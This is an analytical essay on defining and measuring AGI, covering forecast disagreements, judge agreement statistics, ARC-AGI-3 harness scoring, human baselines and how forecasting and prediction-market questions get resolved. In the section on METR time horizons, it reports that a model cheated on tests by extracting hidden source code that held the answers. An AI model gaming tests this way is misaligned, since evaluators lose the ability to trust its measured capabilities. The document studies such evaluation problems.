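| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users | June 2026 | June 2028 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus users | June 2026 | February 2033 |
| HLMI | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Experienced forecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
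| FAOL | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2098 |

These dates span seventy years, but the rows differ in more than their definitions. Comparing the dates that the same people give under different definitions helps estimate how much of the disagreement is about words, while comparing different people under the same definition gives a better idea of how much is about the world.

The AI Impacts survey is the best example of the first comparison because respondents were randomly assigned their questions. Its 56-year gap in 2024 therefore comes from the questions, including their instructions and order. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides weaker evidence. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, its superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. In a survey after the tournament,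 they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or power a comparably profound change. A later deadline should raise the probability, so they must have thought this definition was much harder to meet, unless rather different people answered the survey.

On Metaculus, the forecast date for the harder question was 56 months after the date for the easier one in June. By late July, the easier question's date had moved later, to August 2028, and the harder question's had moved earlier, to October 2032. The gap shrank to 50 months although neither definition had changed. The formula allows for this, since forecasters who expect faster progress after the first milestone should expect a smaller gap. A change in who was forecasting could have the same effect.

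Experts and experienced forecasters gave dates only three years apart when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about AGI under a single definition. People disagreed more on a narrower question in the same survey, which was when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

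Whether differences in definition or disagreements about facts divide forecasts more depends on whether one counts years or compares waiting times. HLMI and FAOL are 56 years apart, while superforecasters and the public are nine years apart. But when the institute asked, the superforecasters' date of 2028 was about two years away and the public's date of 2037 was about eleven, so the public expected to wait more than five times as long. Measured from December 2024, FAOL was only about four times as far away as HLMI.

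The three groups' medians for the end of 2026 were all between 3 and 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began in April, but the groups disagreed about the rate of progress after that. The experts expected task length to slightly more than double in eight months, yet their median date for reaching eight hours, only slightly more than another doubling, was 2030. They may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered each question separately without noticing what the answers implied together. In the second case, some of the apparent disagreement comes from inconsistent answers.

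### What else could explain the gaps

The groups in the table are not random samples of the same population. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 responses (about 10%), and analysed 1,580 of them. Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer. The forecasts also date from different times, and the field changes so fast that the survey from December 2024 was already old when it was published.

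The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which its panel gave a median chance of 80%. Without that assumption, AGI reaches a 50% chance on the date when the institute's forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). For the experts, that date must be later than 2050, so their forecast is further from the HLMI date than the table suggests.

Forecasters may also answer a different question from the one readers have in mind. A result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* had to be reworded because panelists had predicted what other panelists would say rather than the event itself. The AGI question also asks what most panelists will agree on. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks experts will argue for ten years about whether it exists should answer 2045.

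Agreement between forecasts, like agreement between benchmarks, can be misleading because the sources may not be independent. Forecasters read each other's work, and a person who has seen "2047" in the news may give a similar date under a very different definition.

People given the same definition may still interpret it differently. In October 2026, the website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about AGI, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it could not be built. Some of this disagreement may be about what present systems can do, and some may be about how wide a "wide range" has to be.

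## Would two judges give the same verdict?

Researchers in the Cybernews poll gave conflicting answers even though they were all given the same definition of AGI. The poll had no question about a named system, so it can't show how often two researchers would disagree about Astra.

Verdicts can be unreliable for two reasons. First, judges can see the same evidence and disagree about whether it meets the definition. Aguilera Briones gives an example from 2023, when researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. Second, the evidence itself changes when someone runs the test with different software or counts a doubtful result differently. Clearer wording may help judges agree, but it won't stabilise a score that moves by 30 points when someone changes a setting.

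Two judges can agree on a verdict and both be wrong. If AGI were defined as any AI released after 1 September 2026, they would always agree, but they would have to count every new spam filter as AGI. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a less obvious case, an airline booking test in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

### How much agreement is luck

Suppose two judges each decide whether 20 hypothetical systems are human-level.

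| | Judge B says yes | Judge B says no | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A says yes | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Judge A says no | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 20 |

They agree on 16 systems, or 80%. But they would sometimes agree even if neither had read the descriptions. Each judge says yes 30% of the time, so if they gave out verdicts at random in those proportions, both would say yes 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both would say no 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Chance agreement is therefore 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the judges got from chance towards perfect agreement:

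*κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a popular scale, 0.52 counts as "moderate", but Caban points out that the scale comes from behavioural science and has no special authority for AI. He proposes a minimum of 0.80, on a related statistic, when a score is used to decide whether a company may deploy a system or has complied with a rule.

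Kappa is misleading when nearly every case is a "no". If we replace the four systems that both judges accepted in the same table with four that both reject, the judges still split on four systems, so their agreement stays at 80%. However, each now says yes to only 2 of the 20 systems, which raises chance agreement to 82% and lowers kappa to −0.11, worse than chance. Kappa falls because the list no longer has any clear positives for the judges to agree on.

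Anyone who tests a definition of AGI on existing systems will have this problem, because nearly all of those systems are clear negatives. Raw agreement has the opposite fault, since adding a hundred pocket calculators to the original list would raise it from 80% to 97%. Reporting agreement on yes and on no separately is more informative. In the original list, when one judge says yes, the other agrees 67% of the time, and when one says no, the other agrees 86% of the time. In the altered list, those figures are 0% and 89%.

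A high agreement rate is hard to interpret when very little work passes, as with the freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index*. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work as the commissioned work. The evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate is consistent with agents failing at nearly everything, but it can't show whether evaluators would agree about work that was almost good enough.

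Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, which usually make judges more consistent. But some work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, so they switched to an overall judgement. They may have given up some reliability to get a more valid measure.

### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Human judges play no part in scoring ARC-AGI-3. Software counts the actions a model takes to complete each level of a game. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a level, apart from a cap for unusually efficient play, is

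*(human baseline actions / AI actions)²*

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Two people who apply this rule to the same log will get the same number, but Astra received two different scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The standard harness (the software around the model) carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

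The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the "high" setting, the gap is wider, with Astra scoring 54.8% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the one that kept its reasoning. Across all six settings, it scored at most 62.7% on the standard harness and at least 96.7% on the other. Oddly, it did better on the standard harness with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). ARC Prize uses a single run, so we can't tell from the published scores how much of a difference like this is noise.

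Someone comparing models from different companies can reasonably prefer the standard harness, because it gives every model the same interface. ARC Prize adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It also has some reason to distrust specially built harnesses. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but that the model scored 0% in another game with or without it.

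A prospective buyer should care more about how a system works as sold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes this case for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike ChatGPT, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

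Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out software made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. Comparing scores from the two harnesses is much harder to defend. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. The like-for-like figure for Astra was 62.7%.

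### Three ways to count cheating

A choice made after a test can matter just as much. METR measures an AI's "50% time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the AI completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

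| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. An employer could defend this, since a programmer who copies the answer key has not shown that they can write the program. But Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, so 11.3 hours may be too low.

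Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated avoids guessing what it would have done otherwise. This would be sensible if Sol cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks, but excluding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

A security team might count cheating as success, because an intruder doesn't care whether a method was allowed. Doing so is also easier to defend when the instructions leave unclear what is forbidden. METR thinks the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

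A definition that required 40 hours of independent work would exclude Sol under the 11.3-hour estimate but include it under the other two. A definition that required 160 hours, about a working month, would include Sol only if cheating counted as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven full-time working weeks.

The confidence interval for the standard estimate does not reflect this. It ends at 40 hours because it is calculated using only one way of treating cheating. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, but it concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

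### Which humans set the standard

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" cannot define anything in theory, because people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools. This is a good objection to a definition that says only "human-level". A tester can answer it by naming a sample of people, but the verdict then depends on the sample and on how the tester uses its scores.

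ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the environments in ARC-AGI-3, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Both claims can be true. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that 100% means at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each environment. On the 25 public environments, people finished in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). OpenAI's 48% comes from the scoring formula, which gives partial credit for finished levels and penalises wasted actions, so it isn't a completion rate. An earlier version, ARC-AGI-2, had a similar gap. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, at least two people solved each task, but the average person scored 60%.

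ARC Prize also revised or dropped environments that too few people could finish, so the 100% partly reflects selection. *momom2's Shortform* calls the comparison with AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their method to get a striking result. That seems too harsh, since anyone who wants puzzles that people can solve has to discard the ones they can't. But the 100% does not describe any individual. If only one person in five can finish an environment, the chance that at least two of ten testers will finish it is 62%. With twenty testers of the same ability, it would be 93%.

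ARC Prize's baseline for efficiency uses yet another group, the players who completed a given level. If four testers out of ten complete it, the baseline is the number of actions taken by the third most efficient of the four. With its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. Its advantage over a typical person is probably larger, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level.

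We can't conclude that Astra also beat the average person with the standard harness, because its score of 62.7% comes from environments that ARC Prize keeps private, while OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average person comes from the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private environments as harder than the public ones, but according to ARC Prize's testing policy, the set used for Astra is easier. The human testers may not be average either, since they were willing to come to a centre in San Francisco and play for about $130. Sol's 38.3% is easier to interpret, because it comes from the same public games as the 48% and is lower.

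Comparisons with experts have a version of this problem. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in experimental research, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as its expert baseline. An AI exactly as good as those experts would be as likely as each of them to produce the best attempt, so it would beat the better of two on only a third of tasks, and the best of nine on a tenth. A laboratory that can pick the best of several proposals may want this standard, but a system could perform as well as an ordinary expert and still fail it. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in their sample, and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

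*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers who use a human baseline to state the number of participants and their qualifications. Readers can then at least tell whether "expert level" means a typical expert or the best of a dozen.

### Finding out whether judges use the same scale

Judges can also apply different standards without realising it. In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues described a way to detect this in surveys. In one of their examples, people in China reported having more say in their government than people in Mexico did, although Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had governed for decades. Respondents also rated fictional people described in short passages called *anchoring vignettes*. When the researchers ranked each person's self-rating against their ratings of the vignettes,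 the order of the two countries reversed.

The same method could work for "human-level". In an invented example, three judges rate a disputed system and three fictional ones from 1 (far below human level) to 5 (far above).

| System | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: answers routine emails and passes on anything unusual | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B: does an accountant's job for a year with occasional checks | 4 | 3 | 2 |
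| C: does any office job and learns a new one in a week | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| The disputed system | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Where the judge places it | Between A and B | Between A and B | Between B and C |

Judges 1 and 3 both give the disputed system a 3, but Judge 3 thinks it is better than the accountant system and Judge 1 thinks it is worse. Judges 1 and 2 give it different ratings but place it between the same two vignettes, so they may only be using the numbers differently.

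The method assumes that judges rate the fictional systems by the same standard as the real one. This could fail if they are more suspicious of a product whose maker profits from the verdict. The method also assumes that judges imagine the same system when they read a vignette. If one judge assumes that system C can walk around the office and another pictures a chatbot, they are rating different systems.

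Judges might also rank the vignettes in different orders. Someone who cares mostly about learning could rank a quick learner with few skills above the accountant system, while an employer might do the reverse. Adjusting the scale would not reconcile their rankings, because they have different concepts of human-level AI.

### What an expert panel fixes and what it hides

A panel of experts can settle a case when judges disagree, and OpenAI and Microsoft once gave a panel this role in their contract. A panel can consider evidence that a fixed test ignores, such as whether a high score came from cheating. Majority voting can also cancel out individual mistakes. If five members each have a 70% chance of being right and err independently, their majority will be right 84% of the time.

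Experts may share the same errors, though, as forecasters can when they read each other's work. If all five wrongly take "most economically valuable work" to mean office work, adding five more who read it the same way won't correct the mistake.

There don't seem to be any published figures for how well experts agree when they apply a definition of AGI. The closest evidence comes from *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), which recruited 52 AI experts to rate how far current AI could automate particular tasks. Their agreement was 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two judges and for graded ratings. Caban recommends at least 0.67 even for exploratory work. The 0.54 may also overstate how well the experts agreed, because the organisers used extra reviews to keep the ratings of each task close together.

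A panel that announces only its majority verdict hides this kind of disagreement. Suppose 55% of qualified experts would call a system AGI. A randomly chosen panel of nine would say yes 62% of the time, so two such panels would contradict each other 47% of the time, though each would announce a clear answer. Whoever chose a panel's members would also have a good chance of determining its verdict.

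Readers may also assume that a panel checks more than it does. ARC Prize's independent academic panel reviews the testing policy but does not check every result. A panel that rules on individual systems could publish each member's vote, interpretation of the definition, and ratings of a few vignettes. Outsiders could then see whether a five-to-four split came from disagreement about the system or about what "human-level" means.

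## How forecasting questions about AI have been resolved

A forecasting site has to give one verdict on each question, even if judges would disagree, and every forecaster's score depends on it. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can give that verdict. To make this easier, Metaculus tells question writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to define their terms, choose sources that will still be available, and say what happens if a source stops publishing. It rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

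The guidelines also recommend the *clairvoyance test*, which they credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the whole future could answer it without asking what its writer meant. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails because that person would still have to ask what counts as a goal and how to tell who supplied it.

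Metaculus sometimes closes a question without scoring anyone. It resolves a question as *ambiguous* when nobody can establish what happened, and *annuls* it when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover them. Suppose a question asks whether a model will score 90% on some test by December. If two reports give conflicting scores, the outcome is ambiguous. If the model scores 90% on a revised version of the test and the wording doesn't specify a version, Metaculus might annul the question. Before it introduced annulment in April 2023, Metaculus resolved both kinds of question as ambiguous.

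Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret them in different but reasonable ways, one will get a bad score through no fault of their own. Administrators can clarify an open question, but are more willing to do so soon after it opens, when few forecasts depend on the old wording.

### What the two AGI questions require

Metaculus asks when the "first weakly general AI system" and the "first general AI system" will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Both questions were still open in June 2026, with median dates in 2028 and 2033. The table's criteria for the first question come from an early version of it, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The criteria for the second come from a March 2026 copy, Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, and from a play-money market that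 mirrors the question, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Average 90% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam |
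| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages | Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, with one answer per problem |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions |
| Who can do these things | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |
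| Number of systems | One | One |

Either question can resolve through a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by developers that an existing system meets the criteria. Brockman's remark that "we're there" would not count, because he never said that Astra could do these four things.

In these versions, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can vote on a dispute. In its guidelines, Metaculus now reserves this decision for administrators and tells authors not to claim it for themselves.

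The criteria have also changed while people were forecasting. The harder question used to require at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as a 90% average, but the March 2026 copy requires only the average, which is easier to meet. Someone who gave a late date because of one difficult subject may have been right under the wording they read. An early version of the weaker question called the system "an artificial general intelligence", but the present title doesn't use that label.

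### How present systems compare

Current systems probably meet several of these criteria. Astra scored 97.6% on expert-level mathematics, so it could almost certainly reach the 75th percentile on a school mathematics exam. The early version of the question also required that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, which hardly anyone outside the developer could have checked.

A Winograd question asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The cup wouldn't fit in the drawer because it was too tall", for example, "it" is the cup. Language models handle such sentences well, but developers now compete on harder tests, so the newest model may have no published score. Leading models have passed a 90% average on MMLU. The programming criterion looks within reach for systems that can write software, unless the benchmark contains errors. If more than a tenth of the problems had faulty test cases,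 even a perfect programmer would score below 90%.

It is less certain that Astra could meet the Montezuma's Revenge requirement. Its results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it can learn unfamiliar games, but those games are turn-based, while Montezuma's Revenge runs in real time. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against the weaker milestone because of this game and the requirement for a single system.

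Assembling the model Ferrari is the most demanding of the practical tasks because it requires a robot that can handle small parts. One successful assembly is enough, and a "sufficiently similar" demonstration also counts. But someone would have to decide whether building a different kit, or finishing the Ferrari after a person picked up a dropped screw, was similar enough.

### A Turing test modelled on a defunct contest

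The Loebner Prize was a Turing test competition. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes its finals as four rounds in which each judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes. A program won the silver medal if it fooled two of the four judges. The last contest with a similar format was in 2018. The organisers ran a very different version without judges in 2019 and then stopped.

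A forecasting question can refer to a contest that no longer exists, because someone else could run a similar one. But the new organizers would have to decide how expert the judges should be and how often a program must win before it passes "reliably". Even a program that nobody could tell from a person would sometimes lose by chance. Each judge would pick it as the human half the time, so it would fool at least two of four judges in only 69% of contests.

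*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes a much shorter test, with 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes and then chose which one was human. When GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators chose it over the real person 73% of the time, compared with 36% when it had no persona.

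Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. Interrogators chose ELIZA as the human 23% of the time, well below chance, so they were not just guessing. The table shows how often each system would win a four-judge contest if every judge were as easy to fool as these participants and decided independently.

| System | Chance of fooling one judge | Chance of fooling at least two of four |
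| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | 94% |
| A perfect imitation of a person | 50% | 69% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% | 45% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 23% |

A program from the 1960s would win nearly a quarter of such contests, so winning one would be poor evidence that the first criterion had been met. A typical five-minute game was eight messages long, and 61% of games involved small talk. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or tried a trick such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, but few did either. Loebner judges would have been harder to fool, because an expert with 25 minutes could try many such tricks and return to any weakness they found.

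Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was still open in October 2025, months after Jones and Bergen published their Turing test result, and the median forecast was May 2029. One trader in a Manifold market on AGI objected that many people would also fail such a test if the examiners suspected them of being machines. In Jones and Bergen's games against GPT-4.5 with its persona, interrogators took the real person for the machine 73% of the time.

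### Why one system has to do everything

Both Metaculus questions require a "unified" system that can, for instance, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress during a game. This requirement is meant to exclude collections of specialised programs, so a separate game-playing program that explored all 24 rooms would not help a language model qualify.

Modern products make this requirement harder to apply. A language model might write and run its own game-playing program, or pass part of the work to other copies of itself. If the model can explain what it is doing, the system looks unified, even though a separate program is playing the game. The questions were written before such arrangements were common, and their wording doesn't make clear whether these arrangements meet the requirement.

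The Turing test also conflicts with the other criteria. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the Loebner bronze medal in 2018, said a program that knows the exact population of Norway will seem less human than one that answers "no idea". The same system therefore has to hide its knowledge from the judges and show it in an exam. It could do both if it were given different instructions for each task, and it seems fair to count a model with two sets of instructions as one system.

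Developers replace their models every few months, which makes it hard in practice to test one system on everything. GPT-4.5 has a published result on a short Turing test, but the most impressive mathematics results come from later models. For one system to qualify by demonstration, someone would have to run all four tests on it, including old ones that no longer interest its developer.

### Questions about AI that failed

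The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened on 24 September 2021, after the contest had already ended. It closed on 27 October with only five forecasters, who had given a median date of July 2031, and Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous. The published result gives no reason, but the end of the contest is the obvious explanation. Annulment would fit better under the present rules, because the facts were not in doubt.

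Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that a developer had used at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Forecasters gave this a 90% chance, but Metaculus annulled the question, again without giving a reason in the published result. If the government had made no finding, the question would naturally have resolved "No". The annulment suggests that an assumption behind the question had failed, possibly that the executive order requiring developers to report such models would remain in force. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Forecasters could have been right that a developer had trained such a model and still received no credit.

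Metaculus also annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans*, a question about forecasting on Metaculus itself, which had 185 forecasters and a median date of August 2032. The published result doesn't explain this decision either, and the cause is harder to guess. One difficulty is that "better than humans" depends on which humans and which questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists an evaluation in which an AI system had slightly less error than the median superforecaster (0.108 against 0.111), but on questions whose answers were already known. In Metaculus's comparison that spring, described in *FutureEval spring results*, professional forecasters still beat the bots.

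It is unclear whether or how Metaculus resolved *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* As of December 2024, the question had closed with 791 forecasters and a forecast of 60%, and was waiting for an administrator to resolve it. A related question, *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), was still open in October 2025, but that doesn't show whether the test was passed, because the question can't be resolved until AGI is also achieved.

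### What changes when money is at stake

Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi risk money, whereas Metaculus forecasters risk their scores. In one Polymarket contract, traders bet over $200 million on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* reports that he came to a NATO summit in an outfit that the BBC and other outlets called a suit, and the market first resolved to "Yes". Holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token whose owners vote on disputed results, challenged this, and the result changed to "No". Large token holders can vote on contracts they have bet on, so losing traders had reason to suspect the voters even if they voted honestly.

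The other dispute was about whether the deadline applied to an event or to its disclosure. On 1 June 2026, the company Strategy disclosed that it had sold bitcoin during the previous week. Trading was still open on a Polymarket contract that paid out if Strategy sold any by 31 May, and Hunter Guo, a student in London, bought thousands of contracts. Polymarket then clarified that the sale had to have been made public by the end of 31 May, and the contracts became worthless within seconds. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, 1,838 accounts had bet a total of $3.8 million on a sale, and Guo lost $35,000.

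Guo argued that, under the rule, the outcome depended on when Strategy sold the bitcoin, not on when the sale became public. He seems to be right based on the rule's plain wording. Experienced traders replied that Polymarket had ignored late information in earlier disputes, and that bets might never settle if new evidence could always reopen them. But a newcomer could not have learned about this practice from the contract's text.

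Traders also have a financial reason to look for ambiguities and stay quiet about them until they have bet. Before Kalshi clarified a contract on who would "officially lead" Venezuela, one user wrote in its forum of "a serious mispricing opportunity" and raised the ambiguity with staff the next day. Kalshi says traders can't exploit this because they can't predict how it will rule. That is only partly reassuring, since a trader who buys a contract at 5 cents can expect a profit without being sure of the ruling.

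An AGI contract would have both of these problems. A company could build a qualifying system in December and disclose it in January, and its employees might know in advance which ambiguous requirement the system had met.

### Five ways to lose an answer

Question writers have listed these problems before. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* gives "AGI" as an example of an ambiguous term and warns about "trivial pathways", easy ways to meet a question's criteria without the event its author cared about happening. For AI questions, it is useful to group failures by what was missing when someone had to resolve the question.

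| What goes wrong | Example | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The instrument disappears | The Loebner Prize ends | Write the test's procedure into the question |
| The source disappears or misleads | An official stops issuing findings | Name a backup source |
| Nobody runs the test | No one stages a two-hour Turing test | Fund the test, or set a date after which the question closes |
| The letter is met but not the spirit | A system passes all four tests but is useless at anything new | State the purpose as well as the criteria |
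| The judge has discretion | Voters decide what a suit is | Name the judge and publish their interpretation early |

The source used to resolve a question can be out of date or tampered with. One contract on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end depended on a government website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the site did not change until the 13th, so traders who had bet on the correct day lost. a16z crypto describes another case, in which someone allegedly edited an online map of Ukraine because a contract depended on it.

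The clairvoyance test identifies vague wording in a forecasting question, but it does not always reveal that the question depends on a test nobody will run. If nobody ran a two-hour Turing test, a clairvoyant could correctly say that no system had passed one, but readers would not learn whether a system *could* pass.

Traders on Manifold have bet on whether a system could satisfy the harder Metaculus question without being AGI. The creator of the market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, worried that a rigid system that couldn't develop truly new abilities might pass all four tests. The market probability that the question was too weak was 76%, but only a handful of people had traded, and the creator would decide the result by how comfortable they felt calling the system AGI.

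### How often questions fail

The best published annulment figures come from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), which puts Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. For the same paper, AI agents wrote 1,499 questions. An expert checked a random 100 of them and found that three needed annulling, which implies a rate of about 4%, with a plausible range from 1% to 8%.

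In all three cases, the data needed to answer the question was unavailable. The US government shutdown had stopped one source from collecting it, and the other two sources did not publish it.

Questions about AGI will probably fail more often than this. The machine-written questions all resolved within about three months, while an AGI question may have to last for decades. News events also usually produce a report that someone can check, but nobody is required to run a Turing test. Comparable figures for disputes on Polymarket don't seem to exist.

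Forecasters may not be good at predicting these failures either. In May 2022, Metaculus (2022) asked whether its own question about Russian troops in Kyiv would resolve ambiguously. Forecasters gave this a 50% chance, and the question did resolve ambiguously. Someone with no information could have given the same forecast, though one case can't show how well forecasters predict ambiguity in general.

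### Strict wording or a trusted judge

Strict wording lets forecasters know what they are predicting. If the judge has a lot of discretion, a forecast of 40% combines the chance of the event with the chance that the judge will recognise it, and readers can't separate the two. Discretion can also make forecasters distrust the judge. Another trader in the Manifold market on weak AGI refused to bet because the outcome would be decided by "industry experts", whom the trader called biased.

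Question writers can't foresee everything, and strict rules can produce an answer that hardly anyone believes. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* says that Metaculus questions quite often resolve against the fairly clear answer because of something most people consider a technicality. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* points out that annulling a question throws away people's work, and argues that traders who lobby for annulment may be giving the judge a reason to refuse.

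A trusted judge can settle cases that a question's wording did not anticipate. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet made in 2016 about whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for less than $100. By the end of 2021 it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" or even "restaurant" meant, and the two sides needed an arbiter. For its most important questions, Metaculus sometimes names a "Resolution Council", a person or group with authority to choose the answer that best fits.

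But a judge may be unavailable when a question has to be resolved. Metaculus can replace a missing council member, but a forecaster who relied on the first member's views would then face a different standard. People may also disagree about which criteria the judge should use. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one trader proposed mirroring questions based on a long Turing test, and another called that test useless.

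For a question that closes within a year and uses an existing test, strict wording seems better because little can change before it closes. An AGI question also needs a judge, because some of its tests will probably be obsolete before any system passes them. The judge could rate a few vignettes when the question opens, which would show forecasters how the judge reads words like "reliably" and "unified".

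a16z crypto, an investor in cryptocurrency companies, proposes an AI judge instead. The contract would fix the exact model and its instructions in advance, so traders could inspect them before betting and nobody could change the rules later. This would have prevented Polymarket's late clarification, but the results from Bosse and colleagues are a reason for caution. Their AI judges gave the wrong resolution for four of the 100 checked questions and missed two of the three that needed annulling. Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to trust search results without checking whether the question allowed that source. A judge like this might have given the Loebner question a confident date. In an AGI contract, it might also have to rule on a system built by its own developer.

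## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

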